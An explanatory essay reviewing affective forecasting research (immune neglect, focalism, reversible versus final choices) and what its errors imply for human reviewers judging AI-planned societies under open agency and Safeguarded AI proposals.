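# Errors in predicting feelings, and what they imply for judging unfamiliar AI-planned worlds

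## Predicted feelings, experienced feelings and the reviewer's task

Affective forecasting is psychologists' term for predicting one's own or someone else's future feelings. People do it whenever they choose a job or a spouse. For several decades psychologists have compared such predictions with the feelings that followed, and found that the predictions are often wrong. Researchers have identified a few distinct errors that explain this, but still disagree about how large some of them are.

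In one AI safety proposal, an AI system drafts a plan for a whole society, including where people live, what work remains for them and who decides what. A human reviewer reads the description and must judge whether life there would be good. Nobody has lived that life, so the reviewer has to imagine it rather than ask someone. Research on affective forecasting is largely about the errors people make when they imagine what an unfamiliar life would be like.

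### Planner and reviewer

The division between planner and reviewer comes from the open agency model, proposed by Eric Drexler, who is best known for his early work on nanotechnology. In many scenarios of dangerous AI, a single agent holds goals, makes plans and acts on them. In an open agency, different systems and people fill those roles. Generative models produce a range of plans on request. Other AI systems criticise the plans, humans pick one or ask for revisions, and further systems carry out the chosen plan as bounded tasks with budgets and deadlines. The roles are separate, but one very capable model could in principle fill several of them.

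David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, worked out a more detailed version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His design separates three jobs: modelling the world and finding out what people want from it, planning, and acting. Some AI services would help people put their wishes into a formal language. Others would search for futures that satisfy every recorded wish but that people would probably still hate, so that they can look at these futures and amend the list. Late in the process, the stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide by a collective rule, such as a weighted vote, whether to go ahead.

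davidad does not trust human judgement very far here. He calls the informal ways in which people evaluate outcomes "buggy and inconsistent", and thinks that asking people to evaluate plans is worse still. His remedy is to ask for less. Instead of a verdict on a whole future, he wants a formal property that limits some of the worst things and guarantees a minimum of good ones, for example that everyone can still draw on enough resources for their previous standard of living. That makes the reviewer's job smaller. Someone must still decide which bad things belong on the list, though, and whether a life just above the minimum is one that people would want.

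In March 2024 davidad added a note to the draft saying it had been made "largely outdated" by his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funder ARIA. The programme has since moved further from the draft. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, davidad is now a technical advisor, Nora Ammann directs the programme, and the work centres on tools for proving that AI-written software is correct, with cybersecurity as the first application. So ARIA is not building a planner of societies, but the design still includes human review. In the programme thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann argues that as machines check more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications, which humans have to understand and audit. She also wants diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate over which risks are acceptable.

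### The forecast inside the verdict

A reviewer will judge the planned society to be degrading, free or unfair, and will rarely write down a prediction of anyone's mood. But Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, a long review of the field, argue that many questions about future events stand in for questions about feelings. For example, people want to know whether they will marry because they believe marriage will make them happy.

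Political judgements often work the same way. Take a reviewer who rejects a society without paid work because it would rob people of their purpose. That is a claim about what a human life should contain, and it is also a prediction that the people there would feel useless. One way to find out how much the prediction matters is to suppose that they turn out to feel busy and needed, and see whether the objection weakens. Some objections would survive. A reviewer who turns down a plan because it takes the vote away from a minority does not need to know how the minority would feel about it. I would expect most verdicts on a whole way of life to be mixtures, however, and a mixture is only as good as the forecast in it. (Whether felt well-being is the right standard for judging a society is a separate question.)

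The reviewer also has to predict other people's feelings. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review for donors and policymakers, describes how someone might judge a blind person's happiness. People can't access that person's feelings, so they imagine how blindness would feel to themselves, and they tend to picture becoming blind rather than being blind. A reviewer makes the same mistake by picturing the day the new society arrives rather than everyday life in it.

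### What a forecast contains

Wilson and Gilbert divide an affective forecast into four parts: valence, specific emotion, intensity and duration.

People can usually predict a feeling's valence, meaning whether it will be pleasant or unpleasant. Wilson and Gilbert allow for exceptions when someone experiences something for the first time. For example, a person may expect a roller coaster to be thrilling and find it miserable. This exception is a problem for reviewers, because everyone in a newly planned society would be experiencing it for the first time.

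People can correctly predict whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant and still be wrong about the specific emotion. Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which the psychologists Woodzicka and LaFrance asked women how they would react to sexually harassing questions in a job interview. The women mostly predicted anger, and 68 percent said they would refuse to answer at least one of the three questions. When the researchers asked other women the same questions in what the women believed was a real interview, their main emotion was fear, and all of them answered every question. Both groups found the situation unpleasant, but a plan that relied on people to get angry and resist abuses would still have failed.

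Intensity is how strong a feeling is, and duration is how long it lasts. Errors in predicting the two are hard to tell apart in practice. If football fans are less happy the day after a win than they predicted, they may have overestimated how happy they would be at first, or they may have judged that correctly and missed how fast the feeling would fade. A single measurement is not enough to tell which error they made. For a plan that should last for generations, duration matters more than the first reaction. A reviewer could be right that people would hate a change in its first month but wrong about how they would feel over the following thirty years.

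### Choosing, predicting and living

Economists use the word "utility" for how much weight an outcome has in someone's choices, whereas the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it for pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the economists' sense decision utility and Bentham's experienced utility. They illustrate the difference with a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which shocks him every time he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility, although the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

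Predicted utility, the third kind, is a person's belief about what the experience will be like. The reviewer's forecast is predicted utility, and the approval or rejection that follows expresses decision utility. Experienced utility comes later and belongs to whoever lives under the plan.

Experienced utility itself comes in more than one form. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels while it is happening. Remembered utility is a person's later judgement of the whole episode. Total utility is what the episode should count for, given all its moments. Kahneman and colleagues derive a formula for it from a few assumptions: adding a neutral stretch to an episode changes nothing, improving its moments never makes the whole worse, and raising the level of two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time leaves their ranking alone. If u(t) is the instant utility at time t and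 the episode lasts from 0 to T, then episodes rank by

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

which is the area under the curve of feeling. An hour at a given level counts the same whenever it comes, and two hours count double.

Memory does not follow this rule. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, colonoscopy patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later judged the procedure as a whole. Their later judgement correlated at 0.67 with the average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the last moments, but at 0.03 with the length of the procedure, which varied a great deal. In a second study, with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was milder than what came before, and the patients who got it remembered the procedure as less bad.

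The three authors limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already made felt experience the relevant standard, and they do not think it covers every human outcome. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, explore whether governments could judge policies by measured experience, partly because forecasting errors distort the preferences economists normally rely on.

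### How researchers test a forecast

Researchers test a forecast by comparing a predicted feeling with one experienced later. Both can come from the same people, or one group (the forecasters) can predict how it would feel while a second group (the experiencers) goes through the event. Wilson and Gilbert used the second design in a simulated dating game, where students competed for a hypothetical date and chance decided who won. Forecasters expected to feel worse after losing than the losers actually felt. The experimenters also offered everyone a supposedly mood-lifting herbal drug, and forecasters chose a larger dose to take if they lost than real losers took. This result makes it harder to explain the gap by how people use rating scales.

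When the same people predict their feelings and later report them, making the prediction can change the experience. In another of Wilson's experiments, people who had heard that some weak cartoons were very funny found them funnier, and smiled and laughed more while watching them. Using separate groups avoids this problem, but then nobody can check whether the people who expected the most misery felt the most.

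The timing of the question also affects which kind of utility is measured. In experience sampling, a device prompts people throughout the day to report how they feel at that moment, which approximates instant utility. Asking people afterwards is cheaper, but it measures remembered utility, with the distortions that the colonoscopy patients showed. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* reports two recent studies, one using seven days of experience sampling and the other a fourteen-day diary.

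Studies also differ in what they measure. Most measure mood or happiness, but some measure life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how life is going, as Guitard and Jarden did with 576 people. The two can differ, since someone raising small children might be tired and irritable for most of the day and still sincerely say that life is going well. Researchers can also ask how people feel in general or how they feel about one particular event, and part of the dispute over the size of forecasting errors depends on that choice. "People mispredict their feelings" can therefore mean several things, and a reviewer would need to know which feelings a study measured before using its result.

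### Absolute and relative accuracy

Researchers can score a predicted feeling against the later feeling in two ways. Absolute accuracy is how close the forecast level is to the reported level. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* gives the example of a person who forecasts a positive feeling of 80 out of 100 and then reports 60, an overestimate of 20 points. Relative accuracy is the extent to which higher forecasts go with higher later feelings, and researchers usually measure it with a correlation.

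In a hypothetical case, a reviewer predicts, on a scale from 0 to 100, how people would feel under three plans, and we somehow learn how they would really feel.

| Plan | Forecast | Later feeling | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 60 | +20 |
| B | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| C | 50 | 30 | +20 |

Every forecast is 20 points too high, so the absolute accuracy is poor, but the relative accuracy is perfect, with a correlation of 1. A reviewer who has to pick the best plan will therefore pick correctly. If the job is instead to approve any plan that beats the present, and people today stand at 55, the reviewer will wrongly approve plan B. Forecasts can also be right on average but rank the plans wrongly. If the forecasts for A, B and C had been 30, 40 and 60, their average would have matched the average later feeling exactly, but the reviewer would have picked the worst plan.

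How accurate people seem at predicting their feelings depends on the measure. Mathieu and Gosling reanalysed 16 studies with 1,074 participants, and forecasts were more accurate on the relative measure than on the absolute one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* People sometimes do well on both. In *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001* (2016), Doré, Meksin and colleagues followed 202 Americans for ten years. On a five-point scale, the group's average forecasts of sadness, fear and anger were within about 0.2 points of its average feelings one, two and seven years later. People who forecast stronger negative emotion also went on to report more of it. The participants were predicting their feelings about something that had already happened to their country, which is easier than the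 reviewer's task.

The relative results may not carry over to the reviewer's task. The correlations in both analyses are across people, so they show that people who expect to be the most upset tend to be the most upset. A reviewer has to rank plans, and someone could know who takes bad news hardest without knowing which of two societies would be better to live in.

### The main errors

The most commonly reported error is the impact bias, which is overestimating how strong or long-lasting the feelings after an event will be. In a shorter 2005 article, also titled *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert stress that people make this error even when they know what the event will involve. Several of the other errors contribute to it.

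- Focalism is giving too much weight to the feature one is thinking about and too little to the rest of life.
- Immune neglect is failing to foresee how far one's own reinterpretation of a bad event will speed recovery from it.
- People also underestimate adaptation, the fading of an emotional response to a lasting change in circumstances.
- An empathy gap is a misjudgement of feelings or behaviour in a state, such as pain or hunger, that one is not in at the moment.
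- Distinction bias arises when people compare options side by side and overpredict how much a difference of degree will matter to someone who lives with only one of them.
- Misconstrual is imagining the wrong event in the first place, and it can throw off any part of a forecast, including the valence.

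## Tenure decisions, job rejections and permanent choices: not foreseeing recovery

People recover from many misfortunes sooner than they expect. They find excuses for a failure, decide that they never much wanted what they lost, or come to like what they got instead. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) introduced that term for the failure to foresee these reactions, and looked for it in six studies. Three compared predictions with people's feelings after real events, and three were laboratory experiments on why the predictions went wrong.

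### Break-ups, tenure and an election

In the break-up study, 532 students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through a break-up also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, giving an average of 3.89. Students who had gone through a break-up in the past two months rated their happiness at 5.42, about the same as the 5.27 of students who had never had one. Predictions about starting a relationship were much closer to the happiness students reported. Single students expected to be at 5.79 six months into a new relationship, and students who had been in one for six months or less reported 5.91.

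The comparison is between different people, and only 36 students had a recent break-up. Some of them had presumably ended the relationship themselves and were glad it was over. Students who take rejection badly may also have clung to their partners or avoided relationships.

Gilbert and colleagues next studied tenure decisions, which settle whether assistant professors get a permanent post, because hardly any assistant professor hopes to be denied. They surveyed 33 assistant professors at the same university, who predicted how happy they would be after each outcome, and 67 former assistant professors who had received a decision in the past ten years.

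| Outcome and time since the decision | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| No tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| No tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected to get over a refusal eventually, and their predictions for the later years were about right. But they expected to be far unhappier in the first five years than people who were refused tenure reported being. They also expected tenure to make them happier in those years than it did. However, the figure of 4.71 is an average of only seven people. Those who most dreaded a refusal may also have worked hardest to avoid one, so the people who were refused may have been the ones who minded least.

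The election study avoids that problem because the same people made the predictions and lived through the result. The researchers surveyed 57 voters leaving a polling station during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost to George W. Bush, had predicted their happiness would be 4.07 but reported 5.33. They had also given Bush 2.93 out of 7 for how good a governor he would be, and did not expect his victory to change their minds. A month after he won, they gave him 3.60. Bush had not yet taken office, so nothing he did as governor can explain the change. The voters seem to have come to accept a governor they could not remove.

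Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies and found that the overestimate of bad feelings, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.4, which is fairly large for this kind of research. For good feelings it was between 0.02 and 0.12. The difference is consistent with immune neglect but does not establish it as the cause. A voter may be happier than she predicted because she has come to think better of the winner, or because she was busy that month and hardly thought about politics, which would be focalism.

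### A rejection that was easy to explain away

To separate immune neglect from the other errors, the researchers needed bad news that was the same for everyone but easier for some people to explain away. They told 91 women at the University of Texas about a job that paid $25 for trying out products and advertisements. Each woman prepared answers to 15 questions and read them into a microphone, believing that business students in the next room were listening.

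Some of the women believed that a single business student would decide alone, using questions that had little to do with the job, such as why they had picked their major. The others believed that three students would decide and would reject an applicant only if all three independently judged her unfit. These women also read why each question mattered. About half of all the women then predicted how happy they would be immediately after a rejection and ten minutes later. Everyone got a rejection letter, rated her happiness, waited ten minutes and rated it again.

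The table shows average changes in happiness since arrival, on a ten-point scale. It covers the 39 women who made predictions and whose data the researchers kept.

| Who decided | Predicted at once | Actual at once | Predicted after 10 minutes | Actual after 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One student | −2.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| Panel of three | −2.11 | −0.68 | −2.00 | −1.26 |

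The women expected to feel equally bad whoever rejected them. After ten minutes, those the single student had rejected were as happy as when they arrived, but those the panel had rejected were still more than a point below where they started. Another 39 women who had made no predictions showed a similar difference, so predicting had not caused it.

The women's feelings after the rejection depended on who had made the decision, which exaggeration alone would not explain. If people simply believed that rejections hurt more than they do, or predicted the worst to make themselves try harder, their predictions would be too gloomy, but there would be no reason for their real feelings to depend on who decided. The difference was in the direction one would expect if the women were explaining the rejection away, because it is easier to believe that one student with irrelevant questions got it wrong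 than that three people independently made the same mistake. The women knew who would decide when they made their predictions, but they did not take it into account. They also knew what a rejection would involve, and nothing else important happened during the ten minutes, which leaves little room for misconstrual or focalism.

Gilbert and colleagues conclude that immune neglect "certainly was operating" in their laboratory experiments, which is a stronger claim than their statistics allow. Ten minutes after the letter, the women facing the single student and those facing the panel differed significantly in their actual feelings (p = 0.018). But the claim is that the gap between predicted and actual feelings depends on fairness and grows with time, and the direct test of that pattern was not significant (p = 0.181). Much of the error was also present immediately after the women read the letter,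 when they already felt 1.4 to 1.7 points better than they had predicted and had not had much time to reinterpret anything. So immune neglect is probably only part of the explanation, even in these experiments.

The other two experiments have similar results and similar weaknesses, and none of the three would be convincing alone. In one, students learned that they had the dullest of three personality types. Five minutes later, those with a high opinion of themselves were happier if a computer had classified them than if two experienced clinicians had, but students who only predicted their reaction did not foresee this difference. Some of the groups had just five people. In the other, women read a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a collapsed playpen. Readers were less upset by the version that let them blame the parents and the babysitter, but women who had seen only a summary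 expected both versions to upset them equally. However, that version also described a baby with severe brain damage and only a few years to live, so blame may not fully explain the difference.

### From bad news to recovery

Wilson and Gilbert describe four steps by which people get over an unexpected event. They pay attention to it, react emotionally, look for an explanation, and, once they have one, think about the event less and feel less when they do. If the event is unpleasant, they also have a motive to find an explanation that makes them feel better. A woman the single student turned down might feel hurt, then recall that the questions were silly, then conclude that the result says little about her. A forecaster can easily picture the letter and the hurt. The excuse is harder to picture because people usually make excuses quickly and without noticing. Excuses may even have to go unnoticed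 to work, since someone who catches herself making one may stop believing it. The people Doré and colleagues surveyed after the September 11 attacks may have forecast their feelings so well because they had already begun to make sense of the event.

Everyone has rationalised a bad outcome before, yet people do not learn to expect it. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people rarely make definite predictions about their feelings, and misremember those they do make. When they notice an error, they draw a narrow lesson, such as that roller coasters are less frightening than they look, rather than that they cope well in general. They notice a friend's rationalising more quickly than their own. A reviewer predicting how strangers would feel might therefore do better than someone predicting their own feelings, but participants in these experiments predicted only for themselves.

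Gilbert and colleagues expect immune neglect mainly for bad events because people repair bad moods but have no similar need to repair good ones. But explaining a good event can also reduce the pleasure it brings. Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which students in a library unexpectedly received a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, they were in a better mood if the text on the card made it hard to work out why they had got the money. Other students predicted the opposite. As in immune neglect, they failed to foresee the effect of an explanation, although here nobody was recovering from a bad event.

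Errors about bad events may also be so common because people avoid what they expect to hate, and so never discover that it would have been bearable. They do discover when they were too optimistic, because they seek out what they expect to enjoy. Similarly, a reviewer can find out if people are miserable under a plan she approved, but if she rejects a plan that people would have got used to, nobody ever lives under it and the mistake stays hidden.

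### Later tests of immune neglect

In the 1998 experiments, the researchers inferred reinterpretation from who felt better rather than measuring it. Hoerger (2012), in *Coping strategies and immune neglect in affective forecasting*, tried to measure it more directly. In January, 325 students predicted how they would feel on the evening of Valentine's Day. On the day, they reported how they felt and wrote a short account of what had happened. Eight raters with training in clinical psychology scored each account for how well the student had coped. The 237 students without a date felt better than they had predicted (6.34 against 5.26 on a nine-point scale). Coping scores correlated with actual feelings (up to 0.63) but hardly at all with predictions (at most 0.15).

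The 88 students who did have a date felt slightly worse than they had predicted, and their predictions took no more account of coping. Hoerger concludes that immune neglect applies to pleasant events too. That stretches the term, because the coping scores partly measure how the day went, which nobody could fully know in January. Raters gave higher scores for making special plans and for handling a disagreement well, and lower scores for staying home alone. The students also wrote the accounts being scored on the same day as they rated their feelings, so a good mood could have made an account more cheerful. Hoerger replies that actual feelings correlated with predicted ones while coping scores did not, so the scores cannot simply measure mood. That is a fair answer about mood, but it leaves open how much of the coping was reinterpretation.

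Hoerger also summarises two earlier follow-ups by the same group, on football defeats and on the defeat of a favoured presidential candidate. After the football defeats, people's usual coping styles were related to how they felt but not to how they had expected to feel. After the election, the same was true of mental abilities such as working memory. Hoerger cites later work by Tomlinson and colleagues as further evidence that young adults overpredict their reactions to break-ups. These studies all support the general idea by other methods, but none repeats the job interview study, which remains the best evidence that people ignore how easily they will explain something away.

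### Choices that people cannot undo

Someone who dislikes their situation can try to change it or try to see it differently. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, argue that people first try to change it, and start to see it differently once change is impossible. They quote Adam Smith, who thought that everyone would sooner or later adjust "to whatever becomes their permanent situation". If Gilbert and Ebert are right, people should be less satisfied with a choice they can undo than with a final one.

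They tested this with a free photography course at Harvard. Each student photographed things that mattered to them, learned to print two of the pictures, and then had to give one print away, supposedly for the files of the course's headquarters in England. Some students heard that the print would leave immediately and that the choice was final. Others had several days to change their choice. Part of each group only predicted how much they would prefer the print they kept, and the rest reported their actual preference a few days later.

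The forecasters thought the chance to swap would make no difference. Among the 25 students who reported their actual feelings, liking for the print they had kept, relative to the one they had given up, grew more in those whose choice was final than in those who could still swap (p = 0.03). About eleven days after the choice, when nobody could swap any more, the difference remained but was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Only one student asked to swap, and the researchers left her out of the analysis.

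Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment, in which 60 students chose between the art posters they had ranked third and fourth out of nine. They learned only after choosing whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, only the students whose choice was final ranked their poster higher than before. The forecasters again expected no difference. When Gilbert and Ebert described the two versions of the experiment to 89 other students, 66 percent said they would rather take part in the one that allowed exchanges, which had left people less satisfied.

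Later experiments suggest why. *Keeping one's options open* (2011) reports that thoughts connected with a decision come to mind more easily while people can still change it. According to *Reversible decisions*, people who have made a final choice think more readily of the good points of what they chose and the bad points of what they turned down, while people who can still undo their choice think more readily of the bad points of the chosen option and the good points of the other one. A review of this research, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility An Empirical Overview* (2016), describes earlier studies as unequivocal in showing that people who can reverse a decision are less satisfied and have more regrets. The effect of reversibility on satisfaction therefore has more support than the results from the 25 photography students alone. But a print or a poster is very different from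 the institutions someone lives under, so the effect may not extend to them.

### Permanent and reversible colostomies

In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues looked for the same effect where much more was at stake. They studied patients who had a colostomy or an ileostomy. A colostomy leads the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag, and an ileostomy is a similar operation on the small intestine. The researchers followed 71 patients at a hospital in Michigan, of whom 41 had an operation that surgeons could later reverse and 30 had a permanent one.

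One week, one month and six months after leaving hospital, the patients placed their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Patients with permanent operations rose from 5.57 to 6.89 over the six months. Patients with reversible ones slipped from 5.80 to 5.29. Life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, followed a similar course, from 4.06 to 4.52 for the permanent operations and from 4.44 to 3.95 for the reversible ones. The improvement in the permanent group was significant on both measures. The decline in the reversible group was not, so the safer conclusion is that these patients failed to improve. (How fully people adapt to disability in general is a separate question.)

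Smith and colleagues could not assign patients to an operation at random. They argue that anatomy mostly determines which operation a patient gets, and that both groups had similar trouble with symptoms such as leaking bags. But cancer was the reason for 18 of the 30 permanent operations and only 7 of the 41 reversible ones, and a larger share of the permanent group were women. They adjusted for both differences, though the small sample limited how well they could do so.

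The missing patients are a more serious problem. By six months the researchers had usable answers from only 33 people, 19 with permanent operations and 14 with reversible ones. Some patients had died, fallen ill or withdrawn. The researchers also excluded the scores of 13 patients in the reversible group whose operations had been reversed by the last survey, reasonably, because they no longer had the disability. The reversible patients who remained were therefore the ones still waiting, some perhaps because of complications or an unexpected delay. Waiting longer than they had hoped could have lowered their spirits. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared only the 33 patients who had answered both the first and last surveys, but this comparison still leaves out the patients whose operations had already been reversed.

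The researchers also did not ask anyone for a forecast, so the study bears on whether permanence helps people adapt, but not on whether patients would have foreseen it. Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why hope might make it harder to adapt. People may not want to face a loss, or make the effort to get used to it, if it might soon be over. Or they may keep comparing their present life with the better one they hope for, which would make them unhappy even if they tried as hard as everyone else to reinterpret their situation.

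### Settled and revisable plans

Suppose one plan gives families a home for life, and an otherwise identical plan lets them apply every year to move. A reviewer will probably picture a family stuck in a home it dislikes, and prefer the second plan. If she resembles the forecasters in these experiments, she will fail to foresee how much families come to like a home they cannot leave. She may also assume that the yearly chance to move makes people more content, but it could make families who never use it slightly less content, because they would have a reason each year to review their home's faults. She would therefore tend to undervalue settled arrangements and overestimate how good revisable ones feel.

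These findings don't show that permanent plans are better. In the job experiment, the women who faced the less fair procedure recovered faster, but that is no reason to recommend unfair hiring. An arrangement can still wrong people who have made peace with it. Similarly, Smith and colleagues do not think doctors should recommend a permanent colostomy when a reversible one is possible.

Gilbert and Ebert also point out that being able to change a decision is most useful when people know little about the options beforehand and could make a dreadful mistake. A society that nobody has lived in closely fits that description. The photography students chose between two pictures they had taken and printed themselves, so neither choice could go badly wrong. Reviewers' forecasts may also be wrong in either direction, which is a reason to keep a way of correcting the plan, even if having it makes people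 a little less content.

People do not always recover, either. The Happier Lives Institute lists mental illness and chronic pain as the most likely examples of problems that people undervalue because they do not adapt to them in the usual way. If a permanent plan made either condition more common, its residents could not count on getting used to the harm and could not change the plan.

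## California and the Midwest: giving too much weight to what differs

Immune neglect cannot explain every exaggerated forecast, because people also expect too much from good events, which leave them nothing to recover from. In 1996, Democrats predicted that they would be much happier in the week after Bill Clinton's re-election, but when he won, they were no happier than before. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, proposed a second cause. Someone who imagines an election victory thinks only about the victory, and not about the deadlines, dinner parties and flat car batteries that will take up most of the following week.

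Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, had independently described focalism, which they called the focusing illusion. For example, someone imagining a lottery winner's life thinks about the money, but once the win is no longer new, winners mostly think about food, gossip and other ordinary things.

### Students in two climates

Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 undergraduates, about 500 each at Michigan and Ohio State in the Midwest and at UCLA and UC Irvine in southern California. They randomly assigned each student to rate either their own life or the life of a student with the same values and interests at one of the other universities. The students rated satisfaction with life overall and with 11 aspects of it, from −5 (extremely dissatisfied) to +5 (extremely satisfied). They also rated how important each aspect was to the well-being of the person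 they were rating, from 1 to 5.

Students gave other people's lives lower overall ratings than their own, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.79. To keep this from distorting the result, Schkade and Kahneman calculated the predicted gap between the regions using only ratings of other people, some in the rater's own region and some in the other.

The table shows how much more satisfied Californians were than Midwesterners, and how much more satisfied students expected them to be, after adjustment for demographic differences. A minus sign means the Midwestern figure was higher.

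| Aspect of life | Reported gap | Gap Midwesterners predicted | Gap Californians predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Summer weather | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1.72 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Social life | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Job prospects | −0.13 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
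| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Both groups foresaw that Californians would be much happier with their climate, and the Californians' prediction of 2.45 was almost exactly right. Both groups also expected Californians to be more satisfied with their lives, but they were not. More than 1,000 students rated their own lives, so a real gap of half a point would very probably have shown up. The predicted gaps were modest, at around 0.3 standard deviations, so the students thought of California as only a somewhat better place to live.

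The students also rated climate and culture as less important than job prospects, studies, money, safety and social life, which got the highest ratings. But they gave the five climate-related aspects more importance when thinking about someone in the other region (3.28 on average) than about someone in their own (3.06). We would expect this shift from a focusing illusion, although 0.22 points is small.

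To find which aspects could account for the predicted gap in overall satisfaction, Schkade and Kahneman then tested whether the imagined student's region still made a difference after controlling for predicted satisfaction with one aspect at a time. Controlling for winter weather nearly eliminated the difference between regions (the F statistic, which measures how strongly region mattered, fell from 26.6 to 0.2). The difference remained clear after controlling for academic opportunities (15.4) and grew after controlling for personal safety (40.8). Students who expected Californians to be more satisfied therefore seem to have had the weather in mind.

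Cultural opportunities accounted for the gap just as well as winter weather did. Students in the two regions were about equally satisfied with their cultural opportunities, so the forecasters were wrong about that satisfaction itself, not only about how much it matters to life overall. Schkade and Kahneman call this another focusing effect. They argue that Los Angeles offers more culture than Columbus or Ann Arbor, but that culture plays a smaller part in students' lives than people imagine. That is plausible, but the forecasters also expected better job prospects and less safety in California, and neither expectation matched what students reported. As Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge, a generally favorable view of California may have raised several of the ratings at once. The study is good evidence that people overrated life in California, but it doesn't show how much of the error came from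 giving climate too much weight.

### What equal satisfaction leaves out

Schkade and Kahneman compared different people at a single point in time, and nobody in the study moved. Students who hate cold winters may have chosen a Californian university to avoid them. Also, 78 percent of the Midwestern students were white, compared with 25 percent of the Californians. The researchers adjusted for this, and white students alone gave nearly identical ratings in the two regions (2.95 and 2.98). But adjustment cannot remove every difference between people who live in different places, and the result does not show what would happen to a student from Ohio who moved to Los Angeles.

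All four samples were students, whose daily lives are much the same in Michigan and California. The forecasters also made predictions for someone similar to themselves rather than for themselves. This second limit matters less for a reviewer of social plans, who also has to judge other people's lives.

The choice of measure is also a problem, because people judging their life satisfaction may leave out things that still affect how they feel. Schkade and Kahneman think this happened with the weather. They told half of the students that the survey was about climate and well-being, but this hint made no difference to the results. More direct prompts can change people's answers. In an earlier study by Schwarz, Strack and their colleagues, students' happiness ratings correlated at only 0.12 with how many dates they had been on in the past month, but at 0.66 when they answered the question about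 dates first.

Equal life satisfaction therefore does not mean the students' days were equally pleasant. Midwestern students were 4 points less satisfied with their winters, and Schkade and Kahneman do not think people get used to everything: "It is not nice to be cold and wet". If the standard is total utility, the sum of how each moment feels, a hundred slightly more pleasant walks to class count in California's favour even if nobody thinks of them when rating their life. By that standard, the forecasters may have been partly right. Experience sampling could settle this, but the study did not use it.

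### Dormitories and new homes

Housing lotteries avoid the problem of people choosing where they live. In a 2003 study, Elizabeth Dunn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert followed undergraduates whose university assigned them to dormitories at random. Before the lottery, the students predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be in each dormitory a year later. They expected to be much happier in a desirable dormitory than in an undesirable one. Wilson and Gilbert show in their 2005 article that, a year later, the residents of both were almost equally happy.

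The students' predictions depended mostly on the buildings' physical features, which varied a lot, and much less on social life, which varied little. Yet when the researchers asked directly what makes people happy, the students recognised that social life mattered more. In a second experiment, the researchers traced part of the error to an isolation effect, in which people focus on how the options differ and neglect what they share.

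Neglecting common features sounds reasonable, since they can't make one dormitory better than another. A simple model shows where it goes wrong. Suppose that a student's happiness is a weighted sum of how good the building is and how good her friendships are. The difference between dormitories A and B is then

difference = w₁ × (building A − building B) + w₂ × (friends A − friends B)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. If the friendships are equally good in both, the second term is zero, and she can safely ignore it as long as she has w₁ right. But if thinking about the buildings makes them seem more important than they are, w₁ is too large.

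Suppose the true weights are 0.1 for the building and 0.9 for friends, but she predicts as if they were 0.6 and 0.4. If A's building is 4 points better and the friendships are equal, A is really better by 0.4 points, and she predicts 2.4. She still picks the right dormitory, so her relative accuracy is fine. But if friendships are 1 point better in B and A's building is still 4 points better, B is really better by 0.5 points, while she predicts A will be better by 2. Focalism is most harmful when a conspicuous advantage comes with a small loss in something more important.

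House hunters face the same trade-off. In a comment quoted in UBC News' *The psychology of buying and selling a house* (2016), Dunn warned that buyers easily get caught up in comparing physical features, and urged them to consider how a place would shape their social relationships. In *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?* (2020), Odermatt and Stutzer used surveys that followed the same people over time to compare buyers' predictions of their life satisfaction in five years with what they later reported. Buyers were more satisfied with their lives after moving into the home they had bought, but in the long run the increase was smaller than they had predicted. The abstract of the 2022 version, reproduced by Neuroscience News, limits this finding to people for whom buying the home was a main reason for moving. That fits focalism, because those buyers presumably had the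 purchase most in mind, but it would also fit a failure to foresee adaptation, and the comparison does not separate the two.

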